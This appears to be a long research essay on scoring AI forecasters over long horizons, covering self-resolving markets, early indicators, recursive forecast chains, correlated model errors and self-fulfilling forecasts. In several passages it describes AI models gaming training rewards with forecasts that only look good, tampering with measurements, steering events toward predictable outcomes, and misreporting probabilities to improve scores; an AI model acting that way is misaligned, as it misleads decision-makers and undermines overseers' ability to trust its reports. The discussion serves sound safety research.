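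Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then each trader's best strategy, provided that the trader expects everyone else to be honest. They also assume that traders are perfectly rational, don't mind risk and start from the same beliefs. Different evidence must always lead to different forecasts, so that others can work out what a trader has seen. Every trader must have some useful evidence, but nobody's can be overwhelming. Finally, given the outcome, one trader's evidence must not help to predict another's. The market also has bad equilibria, such as one where everybody repeats the same number, but traders earn nothing in that one.

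The paper suggests long-range economic forecasts as one use and calls for experiments. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, warns against drawing on a superficially similar case. Researchers once ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate and paid traders according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but its traders had expected to be paid according to the real results. If traders in an ordinary market all know that it will settle at its own final price, they have reason to bet on one another's sentiment.

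### What an early sign can tell

A tester can wait for a nearer event that should be connected with the distant one, instead of relying on other people's opinions. For example, participants in the 2022 tournament predicted how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by 2024, as an early sign of later risk.

How much such an indicator reveals depends on how differently it behaves when the distant event is coming and when it isn't. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance of happening by 2060. A warning sign by 2030 has a 60% chance if the disaster is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. Overall, the sign then has a 36% chance of appearing, since 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. If it appears, the chance of disaster rises to

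0.12 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 33%,

and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 12.5%. The uncertainty *p*(1 − *p*) was 0.16 before and is 0.15 on average afterwards, so the sign removes only about 6% of it. A much better sign, with a 90% chance before a disaster and 10% otherwise, would remove 53%.

An early sign is even weaker evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose one system gives the disaster a 2% chance and another gives it 40%, and both use the 60% and 30% figures for the weaker sign. They should then give the sign a 31% and a 42% chance, respectively. If it appears, that favours the second system by a factor of about 1.4. Even the disaster itself would favour that system by only a factor of 20.

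Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters and experts in the tournament agreed on many of the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were meant to predict. If both sides expect the same events by 2030, we can't use those events to tell which side is right about 2100.

Some indicators did separate the superforecasters from the experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which favours the experts by a factor of nearly four on the speed of AI progress. The result is much weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can expect very capable AI and still think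 it will be safe.

The connection between an early sign and the distant event is also a long-range forecast, and often nobody can check it. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes scoring people on how well they predict others' judgements of which questions are informative, but this again scores them against opinion instead of the truth. An AI system should at least state how likely the event is if the sign appears and if it doesn't, such as 60% and 30%, before the sign is due, so that it can't reinterpret the result afterwards.

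### A chain of short forecasts

Distant questions pose a further difficulty for AI systems, because developers can reward them only for results available during training. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a common method of training a model on backtests and rewarding it according to the outcomes. In an example from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), the model receives news up to 15 January 2026 and forecasts whether the United States will announce an end to certain tariffs on India before 1 March, about six weeks later.

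A developer can reward a model's forecasts about next month for accuracy, but its forecasts about 2050 only for how good they look now. A model trained in both ways might learn to forecast next month accurately and to give answers about 2050 that only look good. In April 2026, Arun's *Recursive forecasting* proposed a remedy on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The remedy is meant for a model that could forecast well but pursues only rewards it will receive soon.

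The method replaces one long forecast with a chain of shorter ones. Arun's example is forecasting whether a candidate will win an election in early November. In August, the developer asks the model to predict the answer it will give in September. In September, the model predicts its October answer, and in October it predicts the election result. The developer rewards each answer for being close to the next one, and the October answer for being close to the result. If the answers are 50%, 55% and 70% and the candidate wins, the squared errors are 0.0025, 0.0225 and 0.09.

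If every answer is the best estimate of the next, the August answer is also the best estimate of the result. This is the martingale rule that coherence checks use, turned into a reward. It also resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard way of training AI to estimate how well things will turn out. That method moves each estimate *V* part of the way towards the next estimate *V*′:

new *V* = *V* + *a*(*V*′ − *V*).

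With *a* = 0.1, a 50% forecast followed by 55% becomes 50.5%. The full formula also includes rewards along the way and a discount for delay, but neither is needed for the election. Temporal-difference learning is a way to build skill, while Arun mainly wants to give an already skilled model a reason to use its skill, and hopes the method might work fairly well before any such training.

Small biases can build up along the chain. Suppose a model likes to sound optimistic, and gains *cp* from saying *p* in addition to its reward for accuracy. If it expects the next answer to be *m*, it maximises −(*p* − *m*)² + *cp*, which gives

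*p* = *m* + *c*/2.

With *c* = 0.04, each answer is two percentage points higher than the expected next one. A single direct forecast would be two points too high, but the first forecast in a chain of ten yearly forecasts would be 20 points too high. Arun notes that under a logarithmic score the bias can grow exponentially. If the model just can't forecast elections well, that does less harm, because the error enters only once.

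Training should reduce the bias, because each link that is too high produces an error the developer can see. But if forecasts normally move by about ten points a year, detecting a two-point bias takes around 200 independent questions, at the same significance level and power as in the earlier examples. Checking for bias this way is still much quicker than waiting ten years for the outcomes.

Arun sets several conditions for this method. The last forecast must be scored against a reliable measurement of the truth, or the model could give any forecast as long as its later ones agreed. The developer must keep control of the rewards until then, so the method suits events expected well before any AI takeover. The forecasts must not affect the outcome much, and nobody should train another AI to obtain good forecasts from this one, since that AI might learn to tamper with the measurements. The model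 must also believe the developer will carry out the plan.

The condition about the truth is the hardest to meet over decades. In a chain from 2026 to 2036, the first nine years of rewards depend only on later forecasts, probably made by different models. Temporal-difference learning can correct its estimates with many completed runs, but no current model has a completed ten-year run. Developers could train models on chains that end within a year, but they wouldn't know whether the good habits would last over longer ones. The post reports no experiment, and nobody appears to have published a test of the idea by early December 2026.

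### When AI forecasters are wrong together

Any method that compares forecasts with other forecasts can give good scores to forecasts that share a mistake. The risk is greater with AI models than with people, because companies train models on much of the same text and often in similar ways.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how strongly the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro correlate across 568 settled Metaculus questions, where each error is the forecast minus the outcome. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably memorised raised the average to 0.78. For human forecasters, Spiro cites another study's correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent models, while three people with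 a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much as 2.1 independent people.

The figure of 0.77 exaggerates how similarly the models forecast. Both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome, so they would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. If two programs gave every question an independent random probability around 50%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96. The comparison with people is also uncertain unless the other study calculated its correlations in the same way. Still, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts can't remove an error they share.

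Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, compared the forecasts themselves, which avoids the problem of the shared outcome. On 113 Metaculus questions from 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar probabilities. Forecasts from Grok 4 and a model specially trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers tried 101 ways of combining five forecasts from these models. Leaving Grok 4 out of the best combination lowered its score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, even though Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself. The researchers chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it and gave no margins of error, so these differences are approximate.

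The reason is an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average.

If two models give an event probabilities of 60% and 80% and it happens, their squared errors average 0.10, while the squared error of their average forecast, 70%, is 0.09. If both had forecast 70%, averaging would not have reduced the error.

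Language models also share errors on questions of fact. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Other kinds of models share errors too. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that the errors of similar models in an American collection of COVID-19 forecasts often had correlations above 0.95, though the correlations between different families of models were much weaker.

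In a self-resolving market, shared evidence can make dishonesty profitable. If the four later reports in the earlier example came from models that had all read the same article, they would add only one piece of evidence, and the trader would again gain by exaggerating. With reciprocal scoring, a system that shared its reference panel's blind spot would get an excellent score.

One precaution is to use models with different training and give each one different evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes research in which discussion made mixed groups of models more accurate, but not groups made up of copies of one model. Giving each model its own evidence also made the models less likely to follow one another.

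A human panel would be more independent, but perhaps not completely. Spiro compared the average errors of people and models in five subject areas and found a correlation of 0.87 on questions that settled before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. That could mean the models learned some human mistakes from human writing. But five subjects are very few, and the resemblance disappeared on the 60 later questions.

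## Whether short-range accuracy carries over to the long range

Almost every accuracy score for an AI forecaster covers horizons of less than a year. When ForecastBench and Metaculus found AI systems roughly level with expert humans, most of the questions had resolved within months. Anyone who trusts the same systems' forecasts for 2050 assumes that skill over months indicates skill over decades. To check that assumption, we would need to know how fast skill declines as the horizon lengthens, but published figures on this "decay" measure at least three different things.

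### Three kinds of decay

Accuracy can fall because the event is further away. A forecast made today is usually less accurate for 2036 than for 2027, because more can happen before 2036. Accuracy can also fall because the model's training data is out of date. A model that finished training in 2024 lacks two years of news by 2026, and may do badly even on questions about next week. A poor score on long-range questions may also only mean that those questions were harder than the short-range ones.

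A developer can reduce the effect of ageing by training a new model or adding a search tool, and a tester can ask the same kinds of questions at every horizon, but neither step makes the distant future less uncertain. An estimate that doesn't separate the three kinds of decay could make long-range forecasts look much more or less accurate than they are.

### Accuracy and distance

The Good Judgment Project, which produced the original superforecasters, collected some of the best-known data on human accuracy by horizon. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from the project's unpublished fourth-year report that shows forecasters' AUC, a measure of how well their forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate as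 they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks the chart is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" beyond a year.

This is weak evidence that accuracy declines slowly, because most of the project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months. Only questions that stayed open for more than a year could contribute to the 375-day figure, and those questions may have been easier than the rest.

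The sharp improvement near the closing date is also hard to interpret, as a reader of Muehlhauser's article showed with an earthquake example. Suppose a region has a 50% chance of a large earthquake within a year, the risk is the same every day, and nobody can predict the timing. On the first day, the best forecast is 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. Six months later, the best forecast is 100% if an earthquake has happened and 29% if it hasn't, and the expected score is 0.15. With a month left, the expected score is 0.03. The scores improve because less of the year is left to predict, even though the forecaster has become no better at predicting earthquakes.

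Tetlock's first large study, published in 2005, covers longer horizons. According to Open Philanthropy's notes on it, experts' forecasts for one or two years ahead explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and their longer forecasts, mostly for three to five years ahead, explained about 13%. Calibration hardly changed. Muehlhauser had heard that expert accuracy falls towards chance within five years, and found the difference smaller than expected. But the experts had little skill even at the shorter range, so their accuracy could not fall much further. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) adds that the rate of decline depended on the region, the period and the subject.

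### Accuracy and the age of the model

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured the effect of ageing with Daily Oracle, a test built from daily news. A program picks six articles a day, and a language model writes questions whose answers became known when the articles came out, such as the starting price of a new phone. The researchers asked eight models 31,510 of these questions, covering 2020 to 2024. The table gives three models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, which have four options each, so guessing would score 25%.

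| Model | Knowledge cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 71% | 71% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 62% |

Results test forecasting only for the period after a model's training data ends. GPT-4's accuracy fell most in 2023, the year its training data ended. GPT-3.5, which has the longest record after its cutoff, lost six percentage points between 2021 and 2022, then changed by less than three points a year. Its accuracy in 2024 was still well above 25%, but language models had written the wrong options and may have made some of them easy to rule out.

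In this version of the test the models had no search tool, so the age of a model's information and its forecasting horizon were almost the same thing. A model whose information ends in April 2023 is in effect forecasting 20 months ahead when it predicts an event in December 2024, unless the question contains more recent clues.

Search separates the two, because the model can then read the news up to the day before the event. When Dai and colleagues supplied five relevant articles per question, accuracy often improved, but it still fell over the years. Most models' accuracy declined even when they could read the article containing the answer, although it then approached 90%. Dai and colleagues suspect that older models are worse at understanding text about a world that has changed since their training.

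A new model asked in 2026 about 2050 answers soon after its training. The declines in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much less accurate its forecasts are for 2050 than for next year.

### Different questions at different ranges

A change in the questions can hide a decline in accuracy or make one appear. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested AI models on predicting the results of economics experiments from the researchers' published plans. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose training data ended in December 2025, had an average squared error of 0.032 on 36 papers released from January 2026 onwards. On the 21 of those released from May onwards, its error was 0.023, so it seems to have been more accurate on papers released longer after its training data ended.

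But the later experiments also found smaller effects. A forecaster who always predicted no effect would have had an error of 0.086 on the full set and 0.040 on the later papers. Relative to that forecast, GPT-5.5's skill fell from 62% to 42%. This drop isn't good evidence of ageing either, because a few papers have a large influence on the averages. Leaving out the four papers released in January cuts the error of the no-effect forecast from 0.086 to 0.054.

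Longer-range questions can also be easier than short-range ones, perhaps because people tend to ask about slow-moving things when they ask about the distant future. The blogger niplav analyzed short- and mid-range forecasts, and a commenter on the analysis found that accuracy fell with range, as expected, only after adjusting for question difficulty. The mix of subjects also matters. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that giving language models news articles made them more accurate in some subjects and less accurate in others.

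### Two curves that look the same for a year

One way to estimate long-range skill is to measure skill at several short horizons, fit a curve and extend it. An invented example shows a difficulty with this method. Let *h* be the horizon in years, and suppose that skill relative to the base rate follows one of two curves.

| Horizon | 0.8^*h* | 1/(1 + *h*/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.89 | 0.89 |
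| 1 year | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 years | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 5 years | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 10 years | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 25 years | 0.004 | 0.14 |

A 25-year forecast is practically worthless on the first curve, but on the second its error is 14% lower than the base rate's, about the same reduction as Tetlock's forecasters achieved on questions about borders.

Both curves could arise in practice. The first describes a quantity that drifts back towards its average, so that about 89% of one year's deviation remains the next year. After *h* years, the predictable part of the deviation is 0.894^*h* of its original size. Skill depends on squared errors, so it is the square of that, or 0.8^*h*.

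The second curve describes a forecaster who sees the outcome through noise that grows with distance. If outcomes have variance σ² and the noise adds a quarter of that for each year of the horizon, the best forecast explains

σ² ÷ (σ² + σ²*h*/4) = 1/(1 + *h*/4)

of the variation. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* uses a model of this general kind. It estimates how fast the noise grows from statistical forecasts of the long-run results of randomised trials.

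At six months the two curves differ by only about half a percentage point of skill. If half the events happen and the forecaster is equally confident about all of them, telling which curve is right would take around 100,000 independent questions, at the same significance level and power as in the earlier examples. With five-year forecasts, about 550 questions would be enough, but the answers would take five years to arrive. Real data would be harder to interpret, because nobody knows the exact formulas in advance.

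In weather forecasting, researchers can measure accuracy at both short and long range. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) describes forecast skill as falling quickly for the first 10 to 15 days, as small errors in the starting conditions grow, and slowly after that. Extrapolating from the early decline would therefore underestimate skill in the third week.

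The same paper reports that established weather models often do much worse at long range than a simple forecast based on the historical climate. They keep predicting departures from normal after they can no longer do so accurately. Neither invented curve shows this, since both stay above zero. An AI system that makes confident forecasts about 2050 could likewise do worse than the base rate.

Forecasting methods that are well calibrated decades ahead can also be poorly calibrated at longer horizons. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six simple statistical models on long historical records of ten economic variables in up to 18 countries. They found that good calibration was possible at horizons of up to 25 years but not at 50. So even a successful 25-year test, which no AI system has yet had, wouldn't guarantee good calibration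 at 50 years.

### Whether the same forecasters do well at both ranges

Short-range records would still be useful if they showed which forecasters to trust at long range, even if not how accurate those forecasters would be. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hoped to learn whether they do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had settled by mid-2025.

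Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, but they did well on different subjects. On four tests of AI progress, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, compared with the experts' $3.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. With more questions about AI, the experts might have been more accurate overall.

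The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the major risks by 2100, so listening only to the participants with the best short-range records would barely change the estimates of risk. This doesn't show that short-range accuracy is useless as a guide to long-range accuracy, because nobody knows yet whose estimates for 2100 are right.

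There may be a modest correlation that the data are too noisy to show. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of a person's accuracy. If half the variation in the accuracy scores were due to luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √0.5 ≈ 0.21. Even with complete answers from all 169 participants, the study would have had only about an 80% chance of detecting it.

Which forecaster does best can depend on how far ahead the forecasts are made, even when all the horizons are short. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compared AI models with market prices at different times before events settled. Several leading models beat the market well in advance, but the market did better close to the event because its prices reflected breaking news faster. A test that used only last-minute forecasts would have wrongly suggested that the market also beat those models at the longer horizons.

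Randomised trials that follow people for many years offer another test. Bernard proposed a project on the funding site Manifund that would pay 30 forecasters with excellent records to predict the long-run effects of treatments in such trials. These forecasts are about how much an action will change the world, while most forecasting research is about what the world will be like. A similar experiment collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people about seven trials, each with results from at least five years after treatment. Experienced forecasters and academics did better than members of the public.

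That is some evidence that skill carries over to longer-run outcomes. But someone who forecasts a trial's ten-year result nine years after it began already knows about most of the recessions, elections and epidemics that could have affected it, unlike someone forecasting at the start.

In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), Bernard and Vivalt caution that evidence from near-term forecasting, though informative, may not hold when conditions change. Vivalt's data on development programmes show how much results can vary between settings. For 47 combinations of programme and outcome, Vivalt predicted each study's result from the other studies of the same combination. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations. GPT-6 Astra's median error on the 2026 experiments was 0.053, though the two sets of studies are too different for a direct comparison.

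### The case for carry-over

Some forecasting skills, such as combining probabilities correctly and not overreacting to news, are useful at any horizon. Whether the question is about a border changing by next year or by 2050, it helps to start from how often borders change rather than from the latest headlines. Tetlock's nuclear specialists still outperformed the other forecasters at 25 years.

Vivalt's results suggest that AI models have some of these general skills. The models had no search tool and had never been given the experiments' results, but about 80% of outcomes fell within their 80% ranges. Their ranges were also wider for effects that turned out to be harder to predict. A model that gives suitably wide ranges on unfamiliar questions might also do so in forecasts for 2050.

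### The case against

Different causes matter at different ranges. Next month's oil price depends on inventories, shipping and the latest news from producers, while the price in 2050 depends much more on how people travel and heat their homes. A system can be very good at predicting the effects of recent news without being good at predicting slow changes in technology.

Some habits that earn good scores at short range also hurt accuracy at longer ranges. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Suppose a country's borders have a 3% chance of changing each year. A forecaster who always gives a 0% chance of change has an expected Brier score of 0.03 at one year, which looks excellent. The score rises to 0.26 at ten years, slightly worse than always saying 50%, and to 0.53 at 25 years.

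Developers can find such a fault quickly only if it shows up at short range, and training on early rewards may even make the distant forecasts worse. In the simulated games, more capable models forecast quantities better at 30 turns but worse at 210, so developers who checked only the short-range forecasts could miss the problem.

At present, short-range accuracy seems to be a better guide to which forecaster to choose than to whether its long-range probabilities are right. A system that ignores base rates over three months is unlikely to use them well over 30 years, so a bad short-range record is a good reason to reject it. A good record makes a system a better candidate, but gives little idea of whether a 20% probability it gives for 2050 should be 5% or 40%.

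### Results that could settle the question

Once ForecastBench has its three-year outcomes in 2027 and its five-year outcomes in 2029, researchers will be able to compare how accurately the same 2024 models forecast at horizons from a week to five years. The kinds of questions are the same at every horizon, which removes most of the differences between questions. The models also made all these forecasts on the same day, so their ageing won't affect the comparison.

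If the models that did best at one month also do best at three and five years, and still beat the base rate, that will be evidence that short-range accuracy carries over. If the rankings change, or the models that led at one month do worse than the base rate, short-range scores will be a poor way to choose a long-range forecaster. The five-year results could also help distinguish curves like the two in the example. But these forecasts share the same five years of history, so even a thousand of them may contain less information than 550 independent ones.

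Researchers should check calibration and discrimination separately at each horizon. A model's 80% forecasts might come true 80% of the time at three months but only 60% of the time at three years. A separate correction for the longer horizon could fix this miscalibration, but it couldn't restore lost discrimination.

The next large group of tournament questions settles in 2030, about eight years after participants answered them. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare people's accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on the earlier ones. A clear correlation across different subjects would be stronger evidence that short-range accuracy carries over than a correlation within a single subject. Within one subject, someone could do well at both ranges just by being right about one trend, such as the speed of AI progress.

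## Forecasts that change what they predict

In the Bible, Jonah warns the people of Nineveh that their city is about to be destroyed. They repent and the city survives, so the prophecy proves false. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) treats the story as the original self-negating prophecy. If Jonah had put the chance of destruction at 95%, his Brier score would have been 0.90, close to the worst possible, even though his warning saved the city.

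The longer the horizon, the more time people have to respond to a forecast and change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) mentions COVID-19 forecasters who avoided this problem by looking only a short way ahead, before new public-health measures could have much effect. That approach isn't available for long-range forecasts, such as those for 2050.

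Forecasts can also help make themselves come true. Moore's Law began as an observation about the steady improvement of computer chips. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how it became a shared roadmap for the industry. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not improve its chips at the predicted rate. This may partly explain why old forecasts about computing did better than those on other subjects.

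### When the honest forecast scores worst

Suppose a dam has an 80% chance of collapsing by 2050 if the government leaves it alone and a 5% chance if the government reinforces it. The government will reinforce it only if a published forecast puts the risk above 50%. Publishing a forecast of 80% would therefore lower the chance to 5%, while publishing 5% would leave it at 80%. No published forecast can match the chance that results from it, and the best expected Brier score is 0.25, which a forecast of 50% achieves.

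If the event's probability changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast is always self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after publication. Mathematicians call it a fixed point. For example, suppose that publishing a probability *p* of a bank run makes the run happen with probability

*q* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

Setting *q* equal to *p* gives 0.5, the only fixed point. The expected Brier score is

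(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) = 0.25 − 0.6(*p* − 0.5)².

| Published forecast | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

When a forecast affects the event it predicts, the only accurate forecast can have the worst Brier score. The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that the event's probability, *q*, stays the same whatever the forecaster says. If the forecast can change *q*, the forecaster can get a better score by pushing *q* towards 0 or 1, which shrinks *q*(1 − *q*), the part of the expected score that forecasters normally can't change.

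Weaker influence also distorts forecasts. If the actual chance is *q* = 0.08 + 0.2*p*, where *p* is the forecast, the self-consistent forecast is 10%, but the forecaster gets the best Brier score by saying 0%, which makes the actual chance 8%. If a warning lowers the risk, the forecaster can score better by exaggerating it. With *q* = 0.4 − 0.5*p*, the self-consistent forecast is about 27%, but the forecaster scores best by saying 32.5%, which lowers the actual chance to about 24%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that when we ask about future risks, we want answers that turn out wrong because we heard them. But the Brier score rewards the exaggeration only because it makes the outcome easier to predict, and it would equally reward making a disaster certain.

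### What a better scoring rule can repair

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) proves that no proper scoring rule avoids the problem in every case. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point.

They also show that, for a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the actual chance is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. With an influence of 0.2, as in the 10% example, the gap can't exceed ten percentage points.

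For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the gap as small as the designer wants, if the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But the rule must reward accuracy very unevenly. A person might have to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. An AI model trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the rewards are large. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

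In a simulation of 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, the best-scoring forecasts missed the actual probabilities by an average distance of 0.10, the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Forecasts strongly influenced events in these worlds, so the figure is probably too high for a typical forecast about 2050.

Even a forecaster that gives only self-consistent answers may have several to choose from. In another of their examples, the forecast probability of a bank run has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, which is better than that for 60%, although a forecast of 10% probably saves the bank and one of 90% probably ruins it.

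A different way of training can remove the incentive to steer. The developer publishes a forecast, sees how often the event happens, and sets the next forecast to that frequency. In the first bank example, a forecast of 20% leads to a 26% chance of a run, so the next forecast is 26%. The one after that is about 31%, and later forecasts continue to rise towards 50%, reaching 45% after eight rounds. With ten-year questions, eight rounds would take 80 years.

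### Whether an AI system would steer

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conditioning Predictive Models* why training on old text doesn't settle whether a model will consider how its forecasts affect events. The model's forecasts never affected that text, so training neither rewards the model for considering their influence nor teaches it to ignore it. Suppose investors use a model's forecasts of share prices. A model that considers this influence might predict a fall because the prediction would cause a sell-off and so prove accurate. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a powerful model would favour stable, predictable futures even if they were bad. In the extreme case, it might favour a future in which people are dead, because they would then be easier to predict.

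People may act on a forecast even when doing so leads to a bad outcome. Each investor who expects prices to fall is better off selling, even if all of them would prefer that nobody sold. If people do reject futures that look bad, the model has an incentive to find predictable futures that look good but aren't.

Training a model on questions that have already settled gives it no direct reward for steering events, because the outcomes are fixed. The reward arises when a developer trains a model on live forecasts that people act on. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) adds that competition could also favor steering without such training, if systems that happen to influence events score better and so win more users.

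For most questions, the pressure to steer outcomes should be weak. If the self-consistent forecast is 30% and the influence is 0.2, steering improves the expected Brier score by about 0.003. With an influence of 0.02, the gain is about 0.00002, far too small to affect which system ranks first. The danger is greater for forecasts that many people follow, especially in finance. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) identifies interest-rate expectations as the clearest case, because the investors who watch the forecast also largely determine the outcome.

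An AI system's record can also improve because people adapt to its predictions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment with 201 people in which an AI repeatedly predicted participants' choices using a fixed policy. People adjusted their behaviour to the predictions, which made arbitrary predictions more accurate. Anyone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the AI was good at predicting people.

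A forecast that makes itself come true can be accurate and still do harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) argue in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. For instance, if doctors stopped treating patients whom a model predicted would die, the resulting deaths would confirm the forecasts.

### Sealed forecasts

The simplest remedy is to keep a forecast secret until its outcome is known. The forecast then can't affect the outcome, but nobody can use it either. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes sealing only a few forecasts, chosen at random, and rewarding the system only for accuracy on those. Since the system can't predict which forecasts will be sealed, it does best by making every forecast as if nobody will read it.

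In one experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 would therefore earn 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. A self-consistent forecast for that company, one that would come true once published, would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on sealed forecasts but not on published ones. This was intended, because the network had learned to predict profits in a world without its forecasts.

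When a forecast is a warning, people often want to know what would happen if nobody read it. A sealed forecast for the dam would correctly put the risk at 80%, and the government could treat that as the risk of doing nothing. But testing such forecasts means leaving some dams without a warning, and people living below them might object. If a developer sealed 1% of its forecasts, it would need 10,000 questions to get 100 sealed forecasts to score, and it would have to keep each one secret until its date arrived.

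Over decades, it would also be hard to keep the answer from reaching people another way. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a sealed question to a second system, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Hubinger and colleagues raise the same problem with models that reason similarly. If millions of people can ask similar models about 2050, sealing one model's answer does very little to keep the forecast secret.

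A developer could instead ask the model what would happen if nobody read its forecast. This is easy to do, but once people have read the answer, they can never observe the world it describes. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that the model might infer that people would ignore a powerful forecaster only if something strange had happened, such as a hostile AI taking over.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

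Another remedy is to give a separate forecast for each possible response. For the dam, these are 5% if the government reinforces it and 80% if it doesn't. Both are correct whatever the government decides. Boeken and colleagues give the example of climate scientists' temperature projections for different emissions levels. The method works only if the listed responses cover every way the forecast could affect the outcome.

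Suppose a forecaster gives two probabilities that a dam will collapse, *f* if the government reinforces it and *g* if it doesn't. If the government reinforces the dam, the Brier score depends only on *f* and on whether the dam collapses. Two forecasters who gave the same *f* therefore get the same score, even if one said 80% for *g* and the other said 8%, although only the first gave the government a good reason to act. Waiting longer doesn't help, because no one can observe what would have happened without the reinforcement.

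A forecaster whose forecasts influence decisions can sometimes improve its score by lying. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which one policy has a 50% chance of success, another has 25%, and the government picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets the first policy chosen and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first policy 20% and the second 25%, the government picks the second, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false 20% is never checked because the first policy is never tried. Over many such decisions, the forecaster would appear perfectly calibrated while halving the government's chance of success.

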